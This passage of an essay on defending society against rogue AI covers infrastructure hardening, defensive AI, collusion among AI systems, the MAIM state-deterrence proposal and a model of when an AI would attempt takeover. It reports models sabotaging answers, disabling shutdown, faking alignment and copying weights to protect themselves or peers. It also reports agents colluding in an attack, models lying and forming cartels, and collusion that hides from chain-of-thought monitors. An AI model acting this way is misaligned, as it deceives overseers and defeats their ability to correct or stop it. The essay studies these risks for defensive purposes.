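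Buterin calls this kind of hardening "armor the sheep", as opposed to hunting down all the wolves. Kokotajlo agrees that armor is better where it is possible, but points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, since they can't give everyone body armor. Infrastructure has the same problem of scale, so defenders have to choose what to protect first.

Protecting the electric grid is a good first step because water pumps, hospitals and telephones all need power. Large transformers are among the hardest parts of the grid to replace. They can weigh hundreds of tons, manufacturers build them to order, and buyers may wait two to four years. Utilities can store spares, agree on designs that fit several sites and build walls around the most important transformers. Ukraine has put concrete and other barriers around equipment since Russia began attacking its grid in 2022. It has kept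 much of the grid running, though with long blackouts.

Manual controls are cheaper and protect against software attacks. In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Crews drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand within about six hours. A utility that had replaced those crews with automation could not have done this.

Water systems can use physical limits in the same way. If a chemical pump is too small to add a dangerous dose, no command can make it do so. Keeping the water pumps running matters more than storing water, because emergency supplies are hard to deliver. At 15 liters per person a day, a city of a million people would need 500 truckloads of 30,000 liters every day.

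Nuclear weapons already have some of the strongest protections, including separate networks, locks that need codes, and rules that require two people to act together. An AI might find it easier to deceive the people who give the orders than to take control of the weapons. In 1979, a training program made American warning computers show a large Soviet missile attack, and officers recognized the error because other sensors showed no attack. Commanders therefore need several warning systems that don't share software or data. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but human control doesn't help if the humans believe a false warning.

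Robots and drones may become the hardest machines to protect because there will be so many of them. Manufacturers could give each robot a switch that physically cuts power to its motors, and send every software update to a few robots first. Sending updates to a few robots first would expose an update that causes immediate harm, but not one that waits for a certain date. Buying from several manufacturers would help if their robots don't run on the same AI model. Armies already use nets, guns and interceptor drones against hostile drones. Radio jamming works against drones that need a remote pilot but does little against those that steer themselves.

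### What can be ready in time

These defenses take longer to install than software patches, which reach half of all machines in about 100 days. The times below are rough estimates for a determined government in a rich country.

| Protection | Time to put it in place | Does it work without AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Stocks of respirators | Months to two years | Yes |
| Portable air filters in public buildings | One to three years | Yes |
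| Far-UVC lamps in public buildings | Five years or more | Yes |
| Sequencing of sewage in large cities | One to two years | Yes, but AI can help recognize new threats |
| Screening of DNA orders | Months for software, years for laws | Yes, but redesigned sequences are harder to catch |
| A vaccine against a new disease | 100 days to a year | Yes, but AI speeds up the design |
| Manual controls for power and water | Months to several years | Yes |
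| Spare large transformers | Two to four years | Yes |
| Defense against swarms of autonomous drones | Several years | Probably not |

Since most of these protections work without AI, governments can install them before they know whether any advanced system is trustworthy. AI could later speed up manufacturing and construction, but defenders who wait for that help may end up relying on the system they need protection against.

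Governments may hesitate to pay for defenses against a threat that might never come. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that resilience would benefit countries even without a catastrophe. He expects accidents to become a normal part of using AI, partly because closely connected systems leave little time to correct errors. Countries that limit the damage could then overtake countries that reached advanced AI first. The argument is qualitative, but it gives rival governments a selfish reason to harden their own infrastructure, which each can start doing without the others' permission.

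## Using AI systems as defenders

Respirators and spare transformers protect people without any help from AI, but someone still has to monitor alarms, repair software and work out how to stop new kinds of attack. People working alone would often be too slow to do this against an AI attacker. Most defense plans therefore use AI too, which helps only if the defenders can trust it.

### Why defenders would need AI

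GPT-6.2 Astra typically took over a hardened test network in about 15 hours, so a security team that reviews its alerts once a day could miss an entire attack. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) points out that current institutions assume oversight at human speed is enough. An attack can also be too large for people to follow. At 30 seconds per message, one person would need about 15 working weeks to read all the messages that OpenAI's agents exchanged during the Hugging Face attack.

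Defenders would also have to keep up with the attacker's research. If automation made software progress eight times as fast, which was Davidson and Houlden's median guess, human researchers would need eight months to match one month of the attacker's work. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2023) concludes that people facing a smarter-than-human enemy should use smarter-than-human help. He imagines such an enemy using armies of AI "trolls" that each study one person to influence them, and cyberattacks that coordinate millions of viruses.

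Defensive AI would watch networks and other AI systems, repair software, and research countermeasures such as vaccines or better tests for deception. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (otto.barten and Martin, 2025) distinguishes defenses that need no AI, those that need only AI too weak to take over the world, and those that need AI strong enough to do so. Only AI strong enough to take over has to be reliably aligned before anyone can use it. A weaker model can sort alerts or check patches, and its mistakes would be bad but survivable. Research against a superintelligent attacker probably requires the stronger AI.

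One scenario illustrates monitoring by outside systems with an invented AI called LogiCore-7, which runs logistics for a group of companies. It passes every alignment test, then secretly copies itself onto other systems and breaks into the controls of partner warehouses. Security software run by a separate organization detects unusual encrypted traffic, and an independent monitor flags the AI's excessive use of compute. A third AI combines the two warnings for human officials, who isolate the system in time. The scenario assumes that LogiCore-7 can cheat its developer's tests but can't evade the outside monitors, and that the AI advising the officials is honest.

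Another idea is to let aligned AI systems do most of the world's profitable work, so that a rogue AI has trouble earning money. otto.barten and Martin doubt this would be enough, because law-abiding systems can't compete for stolen money or criminal business, and a takeover might not need much money.

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends building and testing AI tools for advice and negotiation now, so that people are already using them when progress speeds up. Early tools would be weaker, but people would have had time to learn their faults.

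### Bengio's network of laboratories

Bengio wants a group of democracies to fund a network of laboratories whose only job is to prepare defenses against rogue AI. He calls this a Plan B, in case regulation and safety research fail. The laboratories would be nonprofit and independent of any government, though governments would pay for most of their work. Their rules would forbid using AI for military or economic dominance. An umbrella organization would coordinate them, set safety standards and perhaps pool their compute. Bengio proposes linking this organization to a global body such as the United Nations.

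Bengio rejects commercial laboratories because investors would want them to sell as much as possible and keep discoveries from competitors. For example, an AI that can't act on its own is safer than one that can, but it has fewer commercial uses. Government laboratories might put national power first. Having many laboratories in many countries also protects against the failure of any one. If one loses control of its AI, or its country stops being a democracy, the others would have systems of about equal ability.

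The laboratories would share their work among themselves but keep much of it secret from everyone else, because a rogue AI could read published defenses and plan around them. They would share some safety methods, and safe advances in fields such as medicine, with the rest of the world. But secrets are harder to keep when more laboratories hold them. If each of twelve laboratories had an independent 3% chance of a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 31%.

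Bengio also intends secrecy to keep the defenders ahead, because he expects rogue AIs to be based mostly on the latest published research. This is plausible for a rogue built by criminals or a small company. But a rogue from the world's leading laboratory would start with that laboratory's unpublished discoveries, and Bengio's network would have to match those too. To do that, the network would need enough compute to keep up with the largest companies, or a legal right to use their models.

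Bengio has since warned, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), that a minority of rogue AIs might defeat a majority of good ones, because the attackers can choose a weapon that favors them, such as an engineered disease. He adds that an AI may behave badly even if its owner means well. He still thinks people should look for countermeasures, so his network is better understood as a way to improve the defenders' odds than as a guarantee.

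### Whether an AI would build its own defeat

The strongest objection to defensive AI has three premises:

1. The strongest AIs will develop the most important defenses.
2. Those AIs may themselves be misaligned.
3. They could quietly do poor work on whatever would stop them.

If all three hold, people could have a long list of impressive defenses with gaps exactly where a takeover would come.

Air filters and manual switches don't require the strongest AIs, so the claim that those AIs will develop the defenses is only partly true. The claim is more convincing for new medicines or protection against superhuman hacking. It also depends on how concentrated the AI industry becomes. In Kokotajlo's account of the *AI 2027* scenario, the AIs of just two companies develop almost all the new technology of 2028 and 2029. Bengio's network is meant to avoid that kind of concentration.

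Whether such AIs would be misaligned is uncertain, but existing models have already acted on goals nobody gave them. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, tested models including GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. All of them sometimes acted to protect themselves or another model. Their methods included deliberately putting errors into their answers, disabling shutdown processes, pretending to be aligned and copying model weights elsewhere. These models are now older, and the researchers detected the behavior. But deliberate errors are the kind of sabotage described in the objection, so the objection is no longer purely speculative.

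An AI might be able to sabotage defensive work without making any errors. Kokotajlo imagined a company whose AI loudly promotes many defensive projects and neglects only the few that would work. Tom Davidson replied in the same discussion that this would be risky for the AI. The company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defenses and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts had a great idea that the AI missed, that would be evidence of sabotage. The company could then train the AI against holding back, which might also remove its misalignment. Davidson doubted that a company would put in this much effort, and was unsure how much it would help.

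Kokotajlo answered that people wouldn't agree on what a gap meant. Outside experts could list ten things OpenAI should do to prevent a dangerous concentration of power, and OpenAI might well be doing none of them. Some people would call this sinister, others would see an ordinary difference of opinion, and little would change. He expects the same argument inside a company that depends on its AI.

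A simple calculation shows how both could be right. Suppose people think there is a 10% chance that the AI is sabotaging the work, and that a saboteur is twice as likely as an honest system to miss a great idea. One missed idea raises their estimate only to 18%, but misses in all five of five independent tests raise it to 78%. Someone who thinks a saboteur is only 1.1 times as likely to miss each idea would still be at 15% after all five. The evidence accumulates, but a group that disagrees about how much weight to give each missed idea may never agree to act.

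Lukas Finnveden, another participant in the discussion, thought the comparison with OpenAI was unfair, because a company's staff have as much power over their AI as the government and the whole public would have over OpenAI if they acted together. Kokotajlo conceded that the situation would be different if everyone at the company distrusted the AI and wanted these defenses. He had imagined that the leaders trusted it and only a few junior employees were worried. Davidson's test therefore seems useful mainly if a company commits to it before the AI has earned a reputation for reliability, and agrees beforehand how many gaps would make the company stop.

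The test also can't reveal a missing idea that no human expert could have had. Neither can checking finished products, since nobody can inspect a defense that was never proposed. Such checks do help catch shoddy work, because people can measure whether a filter cleans the air and run a proof checker on software. Thane Ruthenis, another participant, argued that a superintelligence would exploit bugs in the checker or get people to misunderstand what it had proved. This is a serious problem for complicated software but much less so for a filter.

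### When rival systems fail alike

A multipolar world offers a natural answer to sabotage, which is to ask several rival AIs. Suppose four companies each have an AI, and each AI is untrustworthy with probability 0.5. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one system is sound is

1 − 0.5^4 ≈ 94%

If a shared cause makes all four systems sound or all four untrustworthy, the chance that at least one is sound is only 50%, and adding a hundred more companies wouldn't raise it. If the shared cause decides the outcome in half of all cases and the systems fail independently in the other half, the chance is about 72%.

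One sound system out of four is useful only if people can tell which one it is. If failures are independent, at least three of the four are sound only 31% of the time, so if the untrustworthy systems voted together, a majority vote would often tie or go the wrong way. One sound system can be enough when it shows people something they can check, such as a flaw in a proposed vaccine. Defenders should therefore ask rival AIs to find faults in one another's work rather than to vote.

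Abram Demski doubted that failures would be independent, because even hundreds of companies would train their AIs with similar methods and data. The tests of peer preservation support his doubt, since all the models showed the behavior even though they came from at least six developers in the United States and China. This counts against assuming that a different company's model has different faults, though it doesn't prove that the models would fail together in more serious ways.

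Failures can also spread while the systems are running. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes how one agent could pass a harmful idea or habit to others, or how many agents could encounter the same trigger, for instance in a laboratory's shared code. Either way, hundreds of agents that behaved well in testing might change together, with no long-term plan to deceive anyone. He cites one experiment in which the spread of ideas between agents was easy to limit, but thinks realistic spread may be hard to simulate.

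Anderson recommends that a monitor always be a different model from the agents it watches, ideally from a different model family. Separate training data and separately written code would also help. Bengio's network would have to balance this separation against sharing, so its laboratories might exchange warnings and test results but not models.

Using a rival's AI as a second opinion is also politically difficult. Kokotajlo points out that American leaders wouldn't trust an adviser made by a Chinese company, and thinks they would be right not to. The systems most likely to have different faults may belong to the people with the strongest reasons to mislead. Finnveden suggested that a country could instead use AI from several of its own companies, each supplying different military units. That would make it harder for one faulty system to seize the whole army, unless the systems worked together.

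### Whether misaligned AIs would join forces

Finnveden argued that if there are several misaligned superintelligences and no aligned one, they would probably be willing and able to overthrow humanity together and divide what they took. They would not need to share any goals, because each might prefer a share of the world to a future in which people can switch it off.

Davidson asked why an AI would side with other AIs rather than with people. If even one faction told people about the AIs' plot to gain power, it could expose all the others. He also doubted that the AIs could trust one another, because each would know that the others were lying to people and breaking the law, and revolutionaries often turn on each other after they win. Finnveden answered that the AIs could arrange for each to keep some power afterwards, so that none had to rely on promises.

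An informer would also have to be believed. Finnveden thinks people probably couldn't judge which AI was telling the truth once the arguments became complicated enough. Davidson could imagine evidence that anyone would understand, such as records of an AI trying to copy its own weights. A careful AI might avoid plans that would leave such evidence, but that would at least leave it fewer options.

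Eric Drexler (2025), in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, argues that people can design a group of AIs so that collusion is difficult, even if none of its members is trustworthy. Some AIs would propose answers or plans, others would compete to find faults in them, and people would choose. He lists conditions that make collusion easier or harder:

| Easier | Harder |
|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems |
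| A plot works even if some refuse to join | A plot fails unless everyone joins |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories and opposed goals |
| Any system can contact any other | A few limited channels |
| Repeated decisions that the others can observe | Single decisions with little visibility |
| Everyone knows these circumstances | Each system knows little about them |

Having more systems helps only if they are different. If 20 systems each have an independent 10% chance of reporting a plot, the plot stays secret about 12% of the time, compared with 90% if they are copies that all make the same choice.

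Drexler thinks developers would want many of the conditions in the right-hand column anyway, because competing proposals and critics give better answers. Skeptics reply that systems much smarter than people might find a way around any arrangement people design. The systems might also cooperate without exchanging messages, by predicting one another's choices. And developers don't control their models' goals well enough to make them truly opposed.

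Drexler's proposal is most convincing for AIs that answer questions and then forget them. An AI that defends a network has to remember earlier events, act on its own and share warnings with other defenders. Hugging Face found its intruders by connecting several signals, which would be harder if its monitoring systems could barely communicate. Defenders may therefore be able to use his design to research countermeasures, but only parts of it to respond to an attack.

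### Experiments on cooperation and reporting

*Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like*, a LessWrong post, argues that it is unnatural to expect AIs to cooperate with people but not with each other. Developers increasingly train agents to work in teams, and according to Anderson, OpenAI believes this training was an important reason its agents deferred to one another before the Hugging Face attack. He knows of no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the others. The agents that found the message board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so their behavior isn't a fair guide to how a well-behaved monitor would act.

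Anthropic's experiments show that AIs can also fight each other. When Anthropic gave agents sharing a codebase conflicting instructions about which programming language to use, the agents tried to shut each other down and sometimes used self-replicating malware. In a simulated business competition, Claude lied, threatened rivals and formed illegal cartels. Anthropic blamed part of its training, including training to resist hostile agents. When it left that part out for Claude Opus 4.8, the behavior disappeared. So neither solidarity nor rivalry seems fixed, and developers can change both, sometimes by accident.

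The reasons for peer preservation are unclear. Fortune (2026) reports that the University of California researchers who ran the study suggested the models may imitate human loyalty, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. Neither explanation requires a secret agreement between models, but a monitor that protects other models is equally useless to defenders whether it acts out of something like sympathy or as part of a conspiracy.

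In market experiments with AI agents, *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) found that warning agents they were being watched generally reduced collusion only slightly. In one setup, where the prompt only hinted at collusion, agents colluded significantly more after learning that someone would monitor their chain of thought, yet their written reasoning looked no more suspicious than before. Price fixing is very different from a takeover, but this result is a reason not to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring alone.

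*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes paying AI agents a bounty for flagging suspicious behavior if an overseer confirms it. Separate "shadow agents" could watch messages and prices without taking part in the market, so they would have less to gain from joining a cartel. Even a moderate chance of detection can deter collusion, so the reports wouldn't have to be perfect. But bounties could also encourage false accusations, and the overseer would have to work out who was right.

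Redwood Research thinks developers could train colluding agents to monitor each other when the collusion is a side effect of training for teamwork, because those agents aren't trying to protect their goals from being changed. This would be much harder with schemers, AIs that hide their goals during training, because they would deliberately let real threats through. Early schemers too weak to take over might also behave well and wait for stronger successors. Good results in today's reporting experiments would therefore be weak evidence that schemers would report each other.

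### What the law lets a defender do

An attacker can take over other people's servers, spend stolen money and blackmail officials. A defensive AI that obeys its owner can't, because the owner would be liable. The law might therefore forbid LeCun's "good AI" to stop the bad one. otto.barten and Martin compare five kinds of organization that could run a defensive AI:

| Form | What it could do | Main limits |
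|---|---|---|
| Security company | Protect its clients' systems | Few rights on anyone else's machines |
| Police | Use wider powers against lawbreakers | Can act only after a crime, and only in its own territory |
| Army | Act abroad without following the other country's law | Usually not against its own citizens, and might start a war |
| Security service | Act secretly at home or abroad | Discovery could lead to escalation |
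| Sovereign, which runs the state or closely advises its leader | Anything the constitution allows | May need a democratic mandate of its own |

If a rogue AI had copies in 30 countries, a security company could remove them from its clients' computers, and the police could search for others in their own country. Neither could remove a copy from a server abroad without help. An army or security service might reach that server, but the host country's government could mistake the operation for an attack. A rogue AI that gained power through persuasion alone might never break a law, which would leave the police with no grounds to act.

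Each step down the table gives the defensive AI more freedom and makes misalignment more dangerous. If misaligned, a security program might ruin its clients, whereas a sovereign would already have taken over. Parliaments could instead loosen the rules for defensive AI in general, but this would give powerful systems access to private computers, and such laws might be hard to pass before a disaster.

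Having to obey the law limits defenders less than it might seem, because most defensive work is already legal. Companies can patch their own software, monitor their own AI agents and research vaccines without special powers. Defenders also have advantages that a rogue AI lacks, such as public trust, open communication and the cooperation of the authorities. The law mainly restricts defenders after a rogue system has spread to machines they don't own, because something like RAND's tool AI would have to break into those machines to remove it.

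The owner's consent would solve much of this problem, because a defensive AI could then lawfully stop the rogue AI. Cloud companies could require customers to consent in advance to emergency searches and shutdowns. But some owners might not believe their AI is dangerous, and a few might want it to take over because they think it would govern better than people. An official body would then have to act without their permission, perhaps only after the AI had broken a law.

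## Deterrence between states and against the AI itself

A defensive AI that obeys the law can't enter a foreign data center without permission, and that may be where the danger is. Governments can still try to deter each other from building a system that might go rogue. Deterrence means discouraging an action, in this case through threats, by making it seem not worth the risk. Governments might also be able to deter an AI by convincing it that an attempt to take over would fail.

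### Why a rival's project is a threat either way

The best-known plan for deterring governments is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then running the data company Scale AI.

Suppose an American project hands its research over to AI systems, which soon produce an AI far more capable than any person. If the Americans lose control of it, China is in as much danger as they are. If they keep control, the AI might invent sensors that find every Chinese submarine and mobile missile launcher, or a missile shield that makes a Chinese counterattack useless. Both outcomes threaten China's survival, so China has a reason to disable the project even without knowing which one to expect. The United States has the same reason to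 disable a Chinese project. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that once both governments understand this, neither will try for dominance, because each will assume that the other would sabotage the attempt.

They most fear fully automated AI research, for example by 10,000 copies of a world-class AI researcher that each work 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. They think a government that did this at full speed with today's safeguards would probably lose control of the AI. Officials who expect defeat if they hold back might still accept a risk of more than one in ten. By comparison, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million before the first atomic bomb test. A rival has less reason to accept the risk from another state's AI, since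 it would share the danger without gaining the advantage.

MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power holds back because the other would retaliate, but MAIM relies on acting first. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program.

### From espionage to missile strikes

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks as a ladder, from the least to the most violent:

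| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading a laboratory's internal messages, hacking its employees' phones |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing model weights, corrupting training data, making chips fail more often |
| Open cyberattack | Deleting code, disabling a data center's cooling or a nearby power plant |
| Physical attack | Firing missiles at a data center or its power supply |
| Wider conflict | Attacking many data centers, threatening targets unrelated to AI |

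Sabotage is fairly easy to hide because training a large model is unpredictable even without interference, so a laboratory might blame a disappointing result on bad luck. Physical attacks are hard to prevent, since no current defense protects a building above ground from hypersonic missiles. Building a large data center underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could also sabotage it during the extra years of construction.

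For the threat of attack to keep the peace, governments would have to tell each other which projects they would attack and how they would escalate, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They should build large data centers far from cities and keep advanced chips away from terrorists and reckless regimes, who might ignore threats. Inspections would help governments tell a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service. An AI inspector might one day read a laboratory's code on site and report whether it follows the rules without revealing anything else. Hendrycks and colleagues also want governments to agree not to fortify their data centers, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defenses in 1972.

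That last condition conflicts with hardening. If foreign spies can easily enter a laboratory, it has security holes that criminals could use to steal a model, or that the model could use to escape. Hendrycks and colleagues also want better protection for weights, so a laboratory would have to keep out criminals while remaining open to a hostile state. It could have excellent computer security and no protection against missiles, but then its rivals could stop it only with a missile strike.

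### The decision to sabotage

A government deciding whether to attack can compare its expected losses. Let q be the probability that the rival's project ends in disaster for it, and D the size of that disaster. Let s be the chance that sabotage prevents the disaster, e the chance that sabotage starts a war, and E the loss from the war. Waiting has an expected loss of q · D, and sabotage has one of (1 − s) · q · D + e · E. Sabotage is therefore the better choice when

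s · q · D > e · E

Suppose the government thinks its rival has a 10% chance of losing control of the AI and a 20% chance of keeping control and using the AI to dominate everyone. It rates either disaster as a loss of 100 and a war as a loss of 80.

| Option | Chance of preventing the disaster | Chance of war | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0% | 0% | 30 |
| Good cyberattack | 50% | 10% | 23 |
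| Poor cyberattack | 20% | 10% | 32 |
| Missile strike | 80% | 40% | 38 |

The numbers are invented, but the example shows why the lower steps of the ladder matter. A good cyberattack is worth the risk here, while a missile strike is worse than doing nothing, even though it is more likely to stop the project.

In *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) asks why governments don't already go beyond export controls and use threats or sabotage to stop AI progress. One possible answer, based on the formula, is that waiting has a lower expected loss. If officials think a rival's current project has only a 3% chance of ending in disaster, waiting has an expected loss of 3, compared with 8 for even a cyberattack that was sure to work.

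### Progress is difficult to observe

The calculation depends on a government knowing roughly what its rival is doing. Jason Ross Arnold doubts this in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Intelligence services can count chips and data centers, but a better algorithm is much harder to notice. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, which cost considerably less to develop than leading American models. Progress may also come in bursts too fast for spies to follow, and at a dozen or more laboratories at once. More spying could increase tension, because stolen documents that show how close a rival is to superintelligence can also help the thief build it first.

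Mistakes are dangerous in both directions. China might buy a huge number of chips for a national cloud service, and the United States might mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence and attack. Or American spies might miss a new kind of model until it was too late to act. In the example above, a government that is only 50% sure that its rival's project is the dangerous kind has an expected loss of 15 from waiting and 15.5 from a good cyberattack, so one new intelligence report could change its decision. Each side also knows that the other might attack on a guess, which gives both a reason to attack first.

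Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that inspections would provide better information. They are right that giving up on MAIM wouldn't make a rival easier to assess. But MAIM has to work with the information governments actually have, and the events of July 2026 suggest that it may be poor. OpenAI took nine days to discover that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, even though it had all the records, and a foreign intelligence service would have had much less information.

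### There is no clear line

Governments also have to agree on what would justify an attack. Hendrycks has proposed fully automated research by thousands of AIs as a red line that would trigger a response. Abecassis thinks this is too late, because superintelligence might be only weeks away by then. A country could also approach the line in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. It wouldn't have to aim for automated research, because a model that programs better is usually better at AI research too. Models can also improve a great deal after training, when developers give them better tools.

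He also argues that MAIM is circular. Governments are supposed to gain the right to inspect each other's laboratories by threatening sabotage, but they need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. They could threaten ordinary data centers or other targets instead, but other countries have good reason to resist such blackmail.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence doesn't need exact red lines. American generals have indicated that they would respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure. They have never specified how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. Most laws also use vague words such as "reasonable" and still influence what people do. Hendrycks and Khoja add that, in most projections, automated research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would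 leave rivals time to respond.

Vague red lines probably work best when crossing them takes one conspicuous act, such as causing a blackout. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI have been automating AI research gradually, so foreign governments have had no particular day on which to object.

Abecassis would therefore draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in large data centers, which outsiders can detect more easily. But countries would then have to delay some of the benefits of advanced AI. Threats would also be less believable at that stage, because q is still small and a war would look like an overreaction.

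### Sabotage may only cause delay

Deterrence by denial makes an opponent expect to fail, and deterrence by punishment makes it expect to suffer even if it succeeds. The lower steps of the MAIM ladder rely on denial, so they have to stop a project or at least seem likely to stop it. Abecassis doubts that they would. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can return to an earlier saved version. If they save one every day, an attack they notice immediately sets them back a day, while hidden damage they discover after a month sets them back a month.

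Attacks on hardware may not achieve much more. MIRI estimates that the Stuxnet worm affected about 11% of the vulnerable centrifuges in Iran. If a similar attack destroyed 11% of a laboratory's chips, research would slow by only about 6% under the earlier growth model with λ at 0.5. In the war games Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, and both continued more slowly.

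A delay may not discourage a government that hopes to win everything. If it values superintelligence at 100 and the project costs 10, it will go ahead unless its rivals have more than a 90% chance of stopping it. If they have only a 50% chance, they also need to threaten a punishment that is certain to follow and sets the government back by more than 40, which probably means attacking something other than the project. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, similarly argue that a government loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well try.

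Winning the race may be worth less than governments think, though. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, start from the usual picture of a race between two countries. Each scores 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0, so racing is better whatever the other country does. They then argue that racing increases the risk of disaster, and that the winner might lose control of its AI or fail to dominate anyone. This lowers the score for racing alone to 3 and the score when both race to 1. If one country holds back, the other then gains nothing by racing, so even a modest threat could deter it. Only the order of the scores matters, and a government that still believes winning is worth more would need a much stronger threat to deter it.

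Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also think deterrence could be only temporary. Algorithms and chips would keep improving while the large projects were halted, until somebody could build a dangerous system without a large data center. Hendrycks and Khoja largely accept this. They want MAIM to delay superintelligence for some years, until governments can move to an arrangement they can verify. A country that insisted on racing would also have to spend time and money protecting its project, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions.

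This is a good answer if governments use the time well. Slowing every project equally wouldn't change which one is ahead, but it would give governments time to install air filters, spare transformers and the many other defenses that take years to put in place. Two extra years would help much less if governments used them only to prepare more sabotage.

### The risk of war

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, argue that nuclear deterrence has advantages that MAIM currently lacks. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, people can see the missiles coming and know who fired them, and both sides understand the rules. Under MAIM, states also can't be sure that an attack on an AI project would succeed, or that the victim could still strike back. And an AI might escape on its own, whereas a nuclear missile doesn't launch itself.

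Wildeford and Delaney also point out that a country could deter sabotage. In 2018, the United States declared that it might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might rather risk American domination than a nuclear attack. The United States could go further by hardening its laboratories, hiding their progress and promising massive retaliation. In the formula, this would lower s and raise both e and E until sabotage was no longer worthwhile. They call this strategy risky, but don't think it is obviously riskier than MAIM without clear rules.

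Hendrycks and Khoja consider the nuclear comparison unhelpful. MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, so nobody needs weapons that survive a first strike. It doesn't depend on identifying the attacker either, because the fear of sabotage can discourage a project no matter who the saboteur might be. They regard an attempt to dominate the world with superintelligence as aggression, and sabotage as self-defense. They also warn that the alternative to sabotage might be worse, because a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might go to war if it saw no other way to stop a rival.

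Their answer deals with retaliation and attribution, but the saboteur still has to fear the victim's response. Secrecy may not help, since a government that can't tell who damaged its data center might blame the wrong country. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that better computer security, perhaps with AI finding and fixing the flaws, could make cyberattacks and covert sabotage useless, leaving only missiles. In the example above, a government would then do nothing until its expected loss from waiting passed 40, and fire at that point.

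That point has probably not arrived. AISI's tests on an undefended network suggest that capable hackers can still get into most places, although laboratories have access to the same kind of AI.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that governments expecting sabotage would want AI that can outmaneuver a powerful opponent, and that training for this might encourage a model to seek power. But slower progress would give researchers more time to learn how to control AI. They can't say which effect would be larger, or whether deterrence carries a higher risk of nuclear war than an open race.

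### Why MAIM can't stop a system that is already loose

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) can deter only people who can still decide not to build a powerful AI. Hendrycks and colleagues see little hope of regaining control of one that has escaped. A missile could destroy the data center that produced it, but copies elsewhere would keep running. A single person could also release an unsafe system on purpose, and might not care if a government's data centers were destroyed.

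Accidents are hard to deter too. Nobody at OpenAI decided that its agents should attack Hugging Face, so a threat could only have made the company more careful with its tests. MAIM might encourage that care if governments expected their rivals to attack sloppy projects as well as ambitious ones.

The attack also shows how a conflict could start by mistake. If the agents had broken into a Chinese bank instead, Chinese officials might have traced the attack to an American company days before the company knew about it. They would have had to guess whether it was an accident, a crime or an act of war.

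Sabotage could even cause the loss of control it is meant to prevent. Corrupted training data might make a model less reliable without making it much less capable, and an attack on a laboratory's computers might disable the software that monitors its AI. Stopping a project openly, for instance by cutting off its power, would be safer than secretly damaging it and letting it continue.

### When an AI would attack

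Deterring the AI directly would avoid some of these problems, if it is possible at all. Suppose an AI assigns a value W to a successful takeover, F to a failed one and S to staying put. If its chance of success is p, the average value of attacking is p · W + (1 − p) · F. Attacking is better than staying put when

p > (S − F) / (W − F)

With W at 100, F at 0 and S at 10, the AI attacks if its chance of success is above 10%. If its developer is about to replace it, it might value staying put at only 1, so it would attack at any chance above 1%. The table adds two other cases, also with W at 100.

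| The AI's situation | S | F | Attacks if its chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has a lot of influence and expects to keep it | 50 | 0 | 50% |
| It has a modest role and expects to keep it | 10 | 0 | 10% |
| It has a modest role, and failure would cost it something it values | 10 | −50 | 40% |
| Its developer is about to replace it | 1 | 0 | 1% |

Defenders can compare these thresholds with an AI's chance of completing all six steps to a takeover. An AI with an independent 70% chance at each step has about a 12% chance overall, so it would attack from a modest role but not from a very influential one. If better defenses lowered its chance at each step to 60%, its overall chance would fall to about 5%, and it would no longer attack from a modest role. An AI facing replacement would still attack until its chance at each step fell to about 46%.

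The last case matches the early blitz, and Gruetzemacher also thinks systems in that position may take significant risks. A developer could raise S by storing old models and promising to run them again later. This promise would mean little to an AI that cares only about its goal and expects its successor to abandon that goal.

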